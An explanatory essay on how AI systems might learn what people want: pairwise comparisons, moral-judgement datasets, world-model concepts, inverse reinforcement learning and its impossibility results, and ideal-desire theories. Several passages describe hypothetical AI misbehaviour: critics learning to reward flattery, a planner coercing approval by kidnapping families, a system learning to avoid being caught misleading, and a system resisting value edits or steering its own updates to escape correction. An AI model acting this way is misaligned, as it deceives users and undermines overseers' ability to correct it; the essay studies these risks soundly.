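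The comparisons must also link all the outcomes in a single connected network, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If people compare everyday outcomes only with each other, and disasters only with each other, a developer could add 100 to every disaster's score without changing any of the model's predictions for the pairs people judged. The developer therefore couldn't use those comparisons to work out how much worse the disasters are than the everyday outcomes.

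Differences between people cause a further loss. If half of them always choose A and the other half always choose B, the fitted gap is zero, as if everybody were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that comparisons of two items can't reveal such groups, and that the learner would need people to rank three or more. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) allows for these differences by learning a separate score for each of several values, which somebody has to name first, along with the weight each person gives to each value. It adapts methods for both comparisons and demonstrations, and tests them on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road test, the values were correlated, which made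 the weights harder to learn, because a driver who takes a route that is both quick and cheap doesn't reveal which she cares about. The simulated drivers also weighed values the way the method assumes, but real drivers may not.

### From judgements of described situations

People can judge situations they have never been in from a description. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 such judgements covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The part on well-being comes closest to a desirability score. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. For instance, finding out on your birthday that you have cancer ranks above finding out at your wedding. Other workers ranked the same scenarios, and the researchers discarded those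 on which people substantially disagreed, leaving about 23,000 pairs. They then trained language models to give each scenario a number and tested whether the numbers matched the order people had chosen.

This assumes that the description contains everything relevant and that people broadly agree about it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose cases where both were likely to hold. They left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and recruited only English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In their dataset, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. These choices are sensible for a test of basic moral knowledge, which is what they intended, and they said the dataset was too small to teach a model ethics. But a planner would need scores for the kinds of cases they removed.

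Language models have since learned many such judgements from ordinary text, and developers now often use one as a judge in place of a scorer trained on labelled scenarios. The developer writes down criteria, and the judge rates another system's output against them. One commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay on what a system picks up from training, welcomes this approach because the criteria can be much richer than "people prefer this answer", though they can't go beyond what the judge can assess. The judge also depends on the description it receives, so if a planner's forecast leaves out a distant genocide, even a better judge's score won't reflect it.

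### From other values

All these methods need evidence about the outcome being scored or about something similar. De Font-Reaulx calls scoring outcomes without such evidence the value generalisation problem, and he argues that people solve it every day. For example, he has never run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he knows he wouldn't want one there. He is just as sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, wouldn't want one either, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values, such as health.

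His proposal is for the learner to record the reasons behind people's values, such as the link between jogging and health. The value of an outcome *o* is then the value it has for its own sake, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

value of *o* = *r*(*o*) + Σ over other outcomes *x* of Impact(*o*, *x*)

The impact is the expected value of what happens to *x* if *o* occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, using the probabilities the person believes. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to someone and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, so its impact is −5 − (−20) = 15. If she counts the sore arm as −2, the vaccination is worth 13. If she were already immune, it would be worth −2. A learner that sees her get the vaccine can also reason in reverse and infer that she wants to avoid flu.

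De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with prediction from statistics. A music service can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band because it has data on many other listeners, but no such data exist for an event that has never happened. He argues that a system that knew the reasons behind people's values could easily infer that they would hate an unprecedented catastrophe. He is probably right about most catastrophes, since anything that kills large numbers of people destroys much that they are known to value. The harder cases are outcomes that people would reject even though they satisfy every value on the learner's list. If the learner has missed that people value curiosity for its own sake, the formula may give a high score to a drug that makes everyone healthy and content by removing their curiosity.

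A system still needs a source for the basic values *r*(*o*), and people's behaviour doesn't reveal these any more clearly than it reveals other values. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a system should serve values based on mistakes, such as those of someone who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

### From concepts already in the world model

A system that has read and watched enough human material probably has a concept of human flourishing, because it needs one to understand the phrase. In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI that learns like a human brain might behave, proposed using this concept directly. Developers would look for the part of the network that becomes active when, say, a character in a video talks about human flourishing. They would check that it represents flourishing and not just people saying the words. They would then edit the critic, the component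 that learns how good each thought or plan is, to give the concept a very high value. They would also restrict further learning so that this value could not fade and no other concept could gain a similarly high one.

Byrnes compares this to a person who becomes devoted to the moon after hearing her idol call it wonderful. She might collect moon-themed cards, and she would certainly object to a plan to blow up the moon. Similarly, the system would favor plans that it associates with people flourishing. Byrnes does not claim to know that the result would be good. The developers would have to make the edit after the system had formed the concept but before it could resist them. The system would also need to value useful steps, such as charging its battery, and these might come to compete with the goal they serve.

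His main worry is that the concept of human flourishing is a loose bundle of associations, which may no longer go together in an unfamiliar situation. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he is more pessimistic than before and explains why the problem is easy to underestimate. When a person asks herself whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, she mostly consults her own feelings about whether it is good, so the concept seems to her to extend naturally to any case. The system would have the associations without the feelings, so it could make mistakes that seem blatant to us.

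A commenter replied that language models such as Claude already reason about fairly unfamiliar situations using moral intuitions they learned somewhere. He thinks people also learn much of their morality from culture. For most of history, he argues, people lived alongside slaves and felt little compassion for them, so innate feelings can't explain why most people now condemn slavery. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection, pointing out that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may not be new to a language model. The history of slavery weakens the claim that a system needs human feelings to extend human concepts. But it doesn't show that a system would extend them the way we would, since cultures have extended them in very different ways.

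A 2022 proposal, *Finding Goals in the World Model*, looks for a particular person's goals instead of a general concept. Developers would first train a world model only to predict its observations. One program would search this model for the person and estimate how she would act in various situations, including ones that never arose. A second program would work out which goals best explain those actions, and the planner would then pursue those goals. This is still inverse reinforcement learning, but it can draw on everything the model contains about her, including what it has learned from psychology and neuroscience.

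The second program favours goals that are simple to describe and that the person is good at achieving. In its simplest form, the weight of a candidate goal is

2^(−length of its description in bits) / (probability that a random way of acting would do at least as well as hers)

Suppose the goal of a tidy kitchen takes 10 bits to describe, and only one in 2^20 random ways of acting would achieve it as well as a person does. The goal's weight is 2^(20 − 10), or 1,024. The goal of making exactly the movements she made takes 40 bits to describe. She achieves it perfectly, and perhaps only one in 2^30 random ways of acting would match her, so its weight is 2^(30 − 40), about a millionth of the first. The formula therefore gives a principled reason to reject a score that awards 1 to whatever history the person brought about. If she sometimes leaves cups in the sink, the formula will usually count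 this as imperfect tidying, because adding an exception for cups would make the goal longer to describe.

The proposal discusses most of the serious objections to it. A search for effective pursuers of simple goals might select a chess program, or even a thermostat, unless something else identifies the right person. She may also be so bad at pursuing what she wants that a simpler goal, which she would reject, explains her actions better. And the length of a description depends on the language, so a goal that is short to describe in the system's concepts may be bizarre in hers. The team built a very small working example, but nobody knew how to find a person inside a large neural network and replace her actions with others, as the formula requires. One member later called this the key difficulty in carrying out the plan, though he came to think the plan's main problem was that the learned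 parts of the system might develop goals of their own.

### When two scores agree on every harmless case

Developers can safely collect human judgements only on cases where a mistake does little harm. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a hypothetical chatbot whose critic learns to predict whether people will approve of an answer. The critic can use the world model's internal representations of what is true and what the user believes. The developers hope the critic will learn to value honesty by comparing each answer with what the model represents as true, but it could just as easily learn to compare the answer with what the user believes.

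Suppose users are right about 95 of the 100 questions in the training data, and they disapprove of any answer that contradicts their beliefs. A critic that scores answers by their truth predicts the users' approval correctly 95 times. One that scores answers by whether they agree with the user predicts it correctly all 100 times, so training pushes the critic towards rewarding flattery. If the developers remove the five questions that users get wrong, both critics predict perfectly, and the data no longer favour either. What the critic learns then depends on whether it is easier for the network to compare answers with the facts or with the user's beliefs. More data of the same kind won't help, because the two scores differ only when a user is wrong, as with the two kinds of reporter in the vault example.

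Ordinary reward models show a simple version of this. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they tend to score longer answers higher because a longer answer is more likely to contain what the reader wanted. Developers can find this fault by comparing long and short answers of the same quality, then correct for length. They can't safely run a similar test for a quantity that differs from the intended one only once a system is powerful enough to take control, because a failed test would be a catastrophe.

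Even if people and machines share concepts, training may select the wrong one, since "true" and "what the user believes" are both human concepts. A commenter on the essay adds that a world model learns from rich observations such as images, which strongly constrain the concepts it forms, while a critic learns from a single number. The essay acknowledges that today's language models have an advantage over its imaginary chatbot because they begin by learning from human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they mostly behave well. But it suggests this advantage is unlikely to last as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

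### When to stop correcting the scores

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes asks how long developers should keep correcting a critic when the correction signal is imperfect. The kind of system he imagines learns about the world and learns to score outcomes through two separate processes. It has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but developers could pause the updates to its scoring.

If developers never pause the critic's updates, it comes to match the correction signal ever more closely, including its faults. When the signal is human approval, a capable planner may discover that it can force people to approve by kidnapping their families. If developers stop the updates, the critic won't learn to score such loopholes highly, but it also won't learn how to score new situations. Its existing concepts may then extend to those situations in ways that nobody intended. What it ends up scoring highly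 may also depend on accidents, such as which experiences came first.

Stopping after a fixed time would work if the critic always learned the intended score before the loopholes. Byrnes doubts that it would. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people react visibly only when they catch the system misleading them. In that case the critic would be wrong from the start, and stopping early would preserve the error.

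He finds selective pauses more promising and gives human compassion as an example. On his theory, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present, and largely stops updating this ability when they are absent. The ability still works in their absence, so people care about distant strangers and don't gradually learn that harming them carries no penalty. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* pursues this route as a technical plan for the case where attempts to pause AI development have failed. The same mechanism can also preserve mistakes. Someone who panics at the thought of a spider may meet thousands of harmless ones without losing her fear, because the panic seems to confirm that the spider was dangerous.

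A capable system might also control its own updates, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. If the system already had good values, this would protect them from a faulty signal, but a system with bad values would have the same reason to avoid experiences that might correct them.

Researchers broadly agree that a powerful system that exploited its correction signal would fail disastrously, but they disagree about a powerful system whose developers had stopped correcting it. Some expect it to be just as dangerous, while others expect it to drift gradually or produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more pessimistic view because he thinks many ordinary ideas about what is good rest on confused concepts, although he admits he has no precise argument for it.

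## Why can't behaviour settle what people want?

People often act against their own wishes, so every method that infers wishes from behaviour has to assume something about their mistakes. Even unlimited data may not be enough for a system to learn those mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do or say after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open, even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

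A system could imitate her by following the table, but to do better than she does, it must also distinguish the actions it should copy from those it should correct. If she would forget to lock her door on a busy morning, the table lists this in the same way as everything she does on purpose. A mistake model separates her mistakes from her deliberate actions, and Christiano argues that it is the main part of the task. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour would only let the system imitate her perfectly, including her mistakes.

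Current models of human error, such as the exponential choice rule from the last section, are simple. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and he doubts that listing all the ways they go wrong would be easier than modelling human behaviour completely. It isn't clear what a perfect version of a person would do. The most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what most people want from an AI system. He accepts that a simple model works for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

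### One record, many explanations

Suppose someone takes cake over fruit 80 per cent of the time. For two options, the exponential rule gives

probability of cake = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of cake − score of fruit)))

where β measures how rational she is and equals one divided by the earlier λ. She chooses cake at odds of four to one, so β times the gap between the scores must be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. If β is 1, she is fairly rational and values cake 1.39 more than fruit. If β is 0.1, her choices are nearly random unless a lot is at stake, so the gap must be 13.9. If β is −1, she tends to choose what is worse for her, and she values cake 1.39 less than fruit. All three explanations predict exactly 80 per cent, so watching more meals can't help an observer choose between them.

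The difference between 1.39 and 13.9 wouldn't matter if β were the same for all her choices, because the unit of a score has no meaning. But people take more care over some choices than others. Suppose she also picks the safer of two cars 60 per cent of the time, which makes β times the gap 0.41. If β is 1 for both choices, cake matters to her about 3.4 times as much as a safe car. If β is still 1 for cake but 0.1 for cars, because cars confuse her, a safe car matters about 2.9 times as much as cake.

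Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem arises for any behaviour. They describe a person as a score plus a decision procedure (which they call a planner) that turns the score into actions and contains all her biases. A score and procedure are compatible with her behaviour if the procedure, given the score, produces exactly what she does in every situation. For any behaviour and any score, a compatible procedure exists, because there is always a procedure that ignores the score and produces that behaviour.

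Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. Most observers would say that she wanted to win and overlooked the threat, but three especially simple explanations also fit her moves. She could be perfectly rational and value each move she made at 1 and every other move at 0, in which case she wanted to lose the queen. She could be indifferent to everything and follow a fixed rule that happens to produce these moves. Or she could be perfectly anti-rational, always picking the move she values least, and value each of her own moves at −1 and the others at 0.

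Her behaviour also fits the opposite of the sensible explanation, that she wants to lose but systematically acts against her own wishes. A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* doubted that such reversals matter. If one person runs a business to maximise profit and another runs it identically while trying but failing to maximise losses, he would be suspicious of any claim that they differ in a relevant way. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what they will do, but a system that adopts each person's score and pursues it competently would make the first business rich and bankrupt the second.

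A system that doesn't know the true score can't rule out a large loss by choosing carefully either. Researchers measure this loss as regret, the true score of the best available outcome minus that of the outcome obtained. Mindermann and Armstrong apply Tom Everitt and colleagues' 2017 proof that, whatever the system does, its regret under some possible score is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, a system might have to serve cake or fruit, each of which could score anywhere from −1 to 1. Serving cake has a regret of 2 if cake scores −1 and fruit scores 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, the lowest any rule can achieve.

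### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a compatible explanation's procedure on its score reproduces the person's behaviour, so no compatible explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three degenerate explanations need only that program and a short addition, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does", so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

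Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program for the chess player's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. The degenerate explanations take 100 bits more, while a sensible account of how her attention fails takes 10,000 more. A standard preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so the sensible account starts out less probable than each degenerate one by a factor of 2^9,900.

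The proof that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest assumes a programming language in which basic operations are short. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation takes a single bit, but they would already have to know the right explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong do not prove that sensible explanations are longer, though they give reasons to expect it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation must specify its strength for each person and each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when they hear a new argument or get the questions in a different order. An explanation therefore contains information about both the person who behaved and the person who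 judged the behaviour.

These arguments are persuasive, but the main difficulty doesn't depend on them. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, reversing both its score and its procedure would add only two minus signs to the program, so the reversed explanation would be almost exactly as short.

A commenter on an essay by Armstrong suggested a different test, in which the score must be simple and the person must be good at achieving it. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, uses a similar formula. The commenter's test would reject all three degenerate explanations of the chess game, and the mirror image too. But the commenter noticed that it tends to pick out simple by-products of what people do, such as an increase in disorder. The test also assumes that people are good at getting what they want, which their behaviour can't confirm.

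### What stays open when people make no mistakes

Even if an observer knew that someone always chose perfectly, her choices would fit many different scores. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described one large family of them in 1999, under the name potential shaping. Give every situation *s* an arbitrary number *h*(*s*), its potential. Then change the score of each action as follows:

new score = old score + γ × (expected potential of the next situation) − *h*(*s*)

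The factor γ is the weight the person gives to the next step compared with the present one. An action may gain from the potential of the next situation, but the following action loses that gain, so the same plans remain best.

Suppose a commuter scores the walk home from her office −4. She can also take a bus to a café, which scores −1, and walk home from there, which scores −2. The bus route totals −3, so she takes it. If we now give the café a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0, with γ equal to 1, boarding the bus scores 9 and the walk from the café scores −12, which still totals −3. An observer can't tell from her choices whether she loves boarding the bus and hates leaving the café, or barely minds either.

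*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the difference matters when the world changes. Suppose the company reroutes the bus to a depot, and the walk home from there scores −8. By her own scores, taking the bus now totals −9, so she would walk from the office. The altered scores predicted every choice she made before the change, but a planner using them still gives 9 for boarding the bus. It scores the whole trip at 9 − 8 = 1 and sends her to the depot.

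Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming a score for one action in each situation. For example, in a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up a story scores 0. According to the review, if such an assumption is wrong, the model may fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong scores and wrong predictions about a changed world.

### Assuming particular mistakes

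The most direct reply to the impossibility result is to assume a specific mistake model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman inferred preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. One version divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose a woman can choose cake, which is worth 5 to her as she eats it, or fruit, which is worth 8 because of how she will feel the next day. At the table, she compares 5 with 8/2 = 4 and takes the cake. When she orders a week ahead, she compares 5/8 = 0.63 with 8/9 = 0.89 and chooses the fruit.

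A learner that knows this rule can conclude from the two choices that she values fruit between 1.1 and 2 times as much as cake. A learner that assumes her mistakes are purely random sees her choose each food half the time and concludes that she has no preference. Knowing the bias helps, but the same two choices would also fit a woman who prefers cake and orders fruit to impress her friends, so the conclusion is reliable only if the learner started with the right rule.

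Later work tried to learn the mistake model along with the score. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of possible replies, describes a method that does this with weaker assumptions than noisy rationality, though it still needs some. One option is to start from noisy rationality and adjust the model to fit the behaviour. Another is to train the model on tasks where the person's aim is known, such as winning a game, and then apply it elsewhere. The second option is reasonable if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which is doubtful for someone who is patient at chess but loses her temper with her children.

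A mistake model that is only slightly wrong can produce badly wrong scores. The exponential rule implies that mistakes become extremely rare as the stakes rise. Suppose people follow the rule with β equal to 1, except that they also press the wrong button once in a hundred times, whatever the stakes. A learner that assumes the rule alone asks them about the outcomes from the first section, which were worth 10, 5 and −50. They choose the sure 5 over the disaster 99 per cent of the time, so the learner estimates the gap between the two as the logarithm of 99, or 4.6, when it is really 55. If it fixes the sure outcome at 5, it scores the disaster at 0.4, and the same method gives the good outcome 9.1. Plan A, the gamble with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, then has an expected score of 8.2 instead of 4, so the planner chooses it over the sure 5.

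More data would make this error worse, because the learner would become more certain of the wrong number. Under its assumptions, somebody facing a gap of 55 would press the wrong button about once in 10^24 attempts, so a single slip would make it infer a much smaller gap. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues on the danger that a learner with a false model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Adding a one per cent slip rate to the model would correct the bias, but people would then choose almost identically for a gap of 7 and a gap of 55. The learner could infer that people want to avoid the disaster, but it would have very little evidence for estimating how much.

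### People who are still learning

Most mistake models assume a person errs in the same way throughout the record. Someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers she likes thrillers, and her early choices will mislead a system that takes them as evidence of settled taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer about such a person from her choices alone.

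The first assumption is only that a person learns from experience, so that her average loss compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then find her best option simply by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. If scores run from 0 to 1 and she loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 choices, an observer using this rule loses at most 101.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption, no method can guarantee recovering the rest of her scores. Suppose she watches thrillers every evening. She may enjoy thrillers and hate everything else, or she may like all genres equally. Both possibilities are consistent with successful learning and with everything she does, so the observer's average error may never shrink, no matter how long the record is.

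Under stronger assumptions, an observer can recover all the scores from how often she chooses each option. She must follow the exponential rule with a known β, and her own estimates of the scores must become accurate over time. The average error then shrinks to zero once she has tried every option, provided that none becomes vanishingly rare. However, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to how often she picks her least popular option. If she picks it once in a thousand times, the bound is a hundred times looser than if she picks it once in ten, so the guarantee is weakest for the outcomes people most want to avoid.

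### More than one environment

If the bus company changed its route, watching the commuter would show that the altered scores are wrong, because she would walk when they predicted she would take the bus. According to the review, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine the scores up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different results in each. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person turns scores into choices.

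The choice of environments matters more than the amount of data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies situations in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds, such as rangers planning patrols against poachers. A ranger who always patrols in the same way sees only how poachers respond to that patrol. The paper proves that in some games this leaves a loss that no amount of data can remove, because poachers who score outcomes differently can respond to the old patrol in the same way, even though the best new patrol against them differs.

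If the ranger can vary the patrols to learn more, the loss falls roughly with the square root of the number of encounters, so halving it takes about four times as many. Provably, no method can beat this rate in the hardest games. The guarantee assumes that poachers follow the exponential rule with a known β, and that the poachers' score is a weighted sum of known features.

Neither result overcomes Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which already assumes that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. Changing the environment reveals how she would behave there, but her behaviour in both environments still fits a reversed score paired with a reversed procedure. This ambiguity doesn't matter to the ranger, because the forecast of poaching is the same under both explanations. It does matter for a system meant to help someone, since a reversed score would make it work against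 her.

### Beliefs and wishes together

It is even harder to infer what someone wants without knowing what they believe, as with the woman who pours water onto burning oil. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that beliefs and wishes can't both be recovered from choices without further restrictions, because there are too many unknowns. In a world with ten situations and three actions in each, her choices supply 20 independent frequencies. Describing her wishes alone takes 30 scores, and describing her beliefs about where each action leads takes another 270 numbers.

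The usual solution is to assume either what people believe or what they want. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct, which lets them estimate the scores. A 2025 study of professional tennis players instead assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and inferred what servers believe about the effects of aiming in different directions. That assumption is reasonable in tennis, but people's goals are rarely so clear elsewhere.

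In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind (2025) examined a case that should be easier, that of AI systems whose scores an observer can see. They assume that the system chooses whatever its world model predicts will score best, and that the model is accurate in the environment where the system has been observed. In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments, whose results score between 0 and 1. The observer tries to predict what it will choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

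Two different world models can fit everything the system has done and still lead to opposite choices for these patients. In the example, an observer can conclude from the data only that the system considers the second treatment between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first. Without data, the range would be from 1 worse to 1 better. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice after this kind of change. They also prove that an observer who knows that the environment has changed, but not how, can't rule out any choice.

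The range is even wider if the observer can't see the system's score. Suppose the observer sees a medical marker instead, and knows that when it indicates health, the system's own measure does too at least 90 per cent of the time. In the example, the range is then from 0.64 worse to 0.82 better. Without any such assumption, the observer can learn nothing from the data about which treatment the system will prefer. An observer of people is closer to this case, because nobody can directly observe other people's scores or beliefs.

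### Looking inside the brain, and listening to what people say

Examining how a person's brain produces her behaviour may not settle what she wants either. Armstrong's essay illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent that has two buttons. It keeps pressing one until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing the other until the switch is pressed again. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. Readers know the agent's entire program but still can't tell which account is correct.

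A commenter replied that biology could decide the matter for a real creature, which the switch would have damaged if it reduced the creature's chances of survival and reproduction. But people who use contraceptives reduce their reproduction on purpose, so this test would count a deliberate choice as damage. Brain research could still help. In Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, an explanation only has to reproduce the behaviour, whereas knowledge of the brain could exclude explanations that don't match how it works. Researchers would still need a rule for which parts of the brain count as wanting something and which count as getting in the way.

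Asking people what they want doesn't settle the question either. A smoker can say that she wants to quit, but her answer is already in Christiano's table, and nothing in the table shows whether she is sincere, mistaken or trying to please the questioner. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes assuming that what people say and what they do mostly reflect the same wishes, and adding rules for when the two conflict. Its author was optimistic about this but knew of no work that resolved such conflicts. If the rules favoured actions over words, an AI would buy the smoker cigarettes instead of helping her quit.

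People can nevertheless judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not learn all of these assumptions by observation. A commenter on the survey suggests that we use our own brains to simulate other people's similar ones, and have more trouble with people whose brains work unusually. A commenter on Armstrong's essay thinks we succeed mainly with people like ourselves. Designers could try to build the shared assumptions into a system or have it learn them from people's judgements of each other. They would then be trusting those judgements, which may be poor in the unfamiliar situations where a powerful system would need them.

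People disagree about how many assumptions would be enough. Another of Armstrong's commenters pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out both the indifferent and the anti-rational explanations. He argued that a reasonable number of such examples would leave few harmful scores. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong score is easy to reject, but said that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The sandwich is also evidence only if we already assume that the man didn't want to be stabbed. The commenter is right that the theorem doesn't rule out learning from people once designers add assumptions. But Armstrong's argument about how much they must add is stronger, because the wrong scores that fit everyday examples differ from the right one only in unusual situations.

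### Keeping several mistake models

A designer who can't choose one mistake model might give the system several and have it weigh them by probability. This works when the models predict different behaviour. But the three explanations of the cake eater all predict 80 per cent, so if the designer starts with a probability of 0.9 that β is 1 and 0.1 that it is −1, the system will keep those probabilities however many meals it observes. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* adds that a system which averages over its uncertainty ends up maximising a single score anyway. Here that score puts cake ahead by 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39 = 1.11.

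A more cautious system would act only on what every model in a chosen class supports. If the class contains every β from 0.1 to 1, the system can conclude that the woman prefers cake by between 1.39 and 13.9. Suppose fetching the cake means a wait that takes 5 off its value to her. A system that chooses the option with the best worst case serves fruit, because the cake may be worth only 1.39 more before the wait is counted. A system that minimises its maximum regret fetches the cake, because serving fruit could lose 8.9 while fetching the cake could lose at most 3.6. If the designer adds β = −1 to the class, the system can't even conclude that she prefers cake.

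Being cautious across a class of models also fails if the true model lies outside the class. Suppose a system learns from the people who press the wrong button once in a hundred times, and it considers every β from 0.1 to 1 but not the possibility of slips. It concludes that the disaster is between 4.6 and 46 units worse than the sure outcome, when the real gap is 55. Changing β multiplies all the learned gaps by the same factor, so it never changes which plan scores higher, and every model in the class recommends the gamble.

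## Is there an ideal set of desires to find?

Even a system that knew every belief, wish and habit a person has might not find one correct way to score outcomes for her. Her wishes may conflict, leave some questions open or change over time. Philosophers and AI researchers have therefore proposed scoring outcomes by what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. This gives a single answer only if different ways of learning and thinking would lead her to the same conclusions.

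### Conflicts, gaps and changes

Suppose a woman is deciding where to live. She prefers the city to the suburb because of the shorter commute, the suburb to the village because of its schools, and the village to the city because it is quiet. No score fits a cycle like this. A system can repair it by dropping one preference, but each repair gives a different ranking:

| Preference dropped | Resulting ranking |
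|---|---|
| City over suburb | Suburb, village, city |
| Suburb over village | Village, city, suburb |
| Village over city | City, suburb, village |

The system could drop a person's weakest preference, but which one is weakest may depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the probabilities were identical. If each way of asking makes a different preference look weakest, all the person's answers together won't show which one to drop.

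A person may also have no preference between some options. Suppose a student can't choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist. If she valued them equally, a small pay rise for nurses would make her choose nursing, but she finds the choice just as hard after the rise. A single score can't represent this. If both careers score 50, nursing with better pay must score more than 50, because she would rather be paid more for the same work. Nursing would then also score higher than the violin, even though she still doesn't prefer it.

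One remedy is to give each option several scores. Suppose nursing gets 8 for helping others, 2 for self-expression and 5 for pay, while the violin gets 2, 8 and 5. If one option ranks above another only when it scores at least as high on everything and higher on something, the pay rise makes nursing better than it was but still doesn't rank it against the violin. This describes the student accurately, but a planner that has to enrol her in one course needs a further rule, which it can't derive from her wishes.

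Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and argue that all of them develop as people interact with their surroundings, including technology. Suppose a film service's customer rates demanding films 8 and formulaic ones 3, but after a year of watching formulaic films she would rate those 9 and demanding ones 2. The service should show her demanding films if it goes by her present tastes, but formulaic ones if it goes by the tastes it could give her. It could know both sets of tastes perfectly and still not know which should count.

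Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how systems influence people's preferences, for example by allowing only changes that people endorse on reflection and that don't involve manipulation. That would rule out the worst cases. But a person might object to a change beforehand and welcome it afterwards, so designers would still have to decide which of the two judgments counts.

### What a better-informed self would want

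Philosophers have long tried to explain a person's good by what she would want under better conditions. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that it is what she would desire if she foresaw all the consequences of her options. This would imply that someone who wants to see a film has no reason to look up when it starts, because a fully informed version of her would already know and have no wish to look. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Loeb (1995) rejects these accounts but attributes their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected to what can move her and that her motives are better when she knows the facts.

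Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so handing him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. He proposed that an AI should work out, for humanity as a whole, "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we want to be, and had developed together. It should then act on the wishes that agree.

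To look for a person's ideal desires, the system would take an accurate model of how she decides, change it in specified ways and see what the changed model predicts she would choose. In the simplest case, it replaces her false beliefs in the model with its own better information. If she reaches for a glass of bleach because she believes it is water, the changed model predicts that she would choose water instead. This requires the system to separate what she believes from what she wants.

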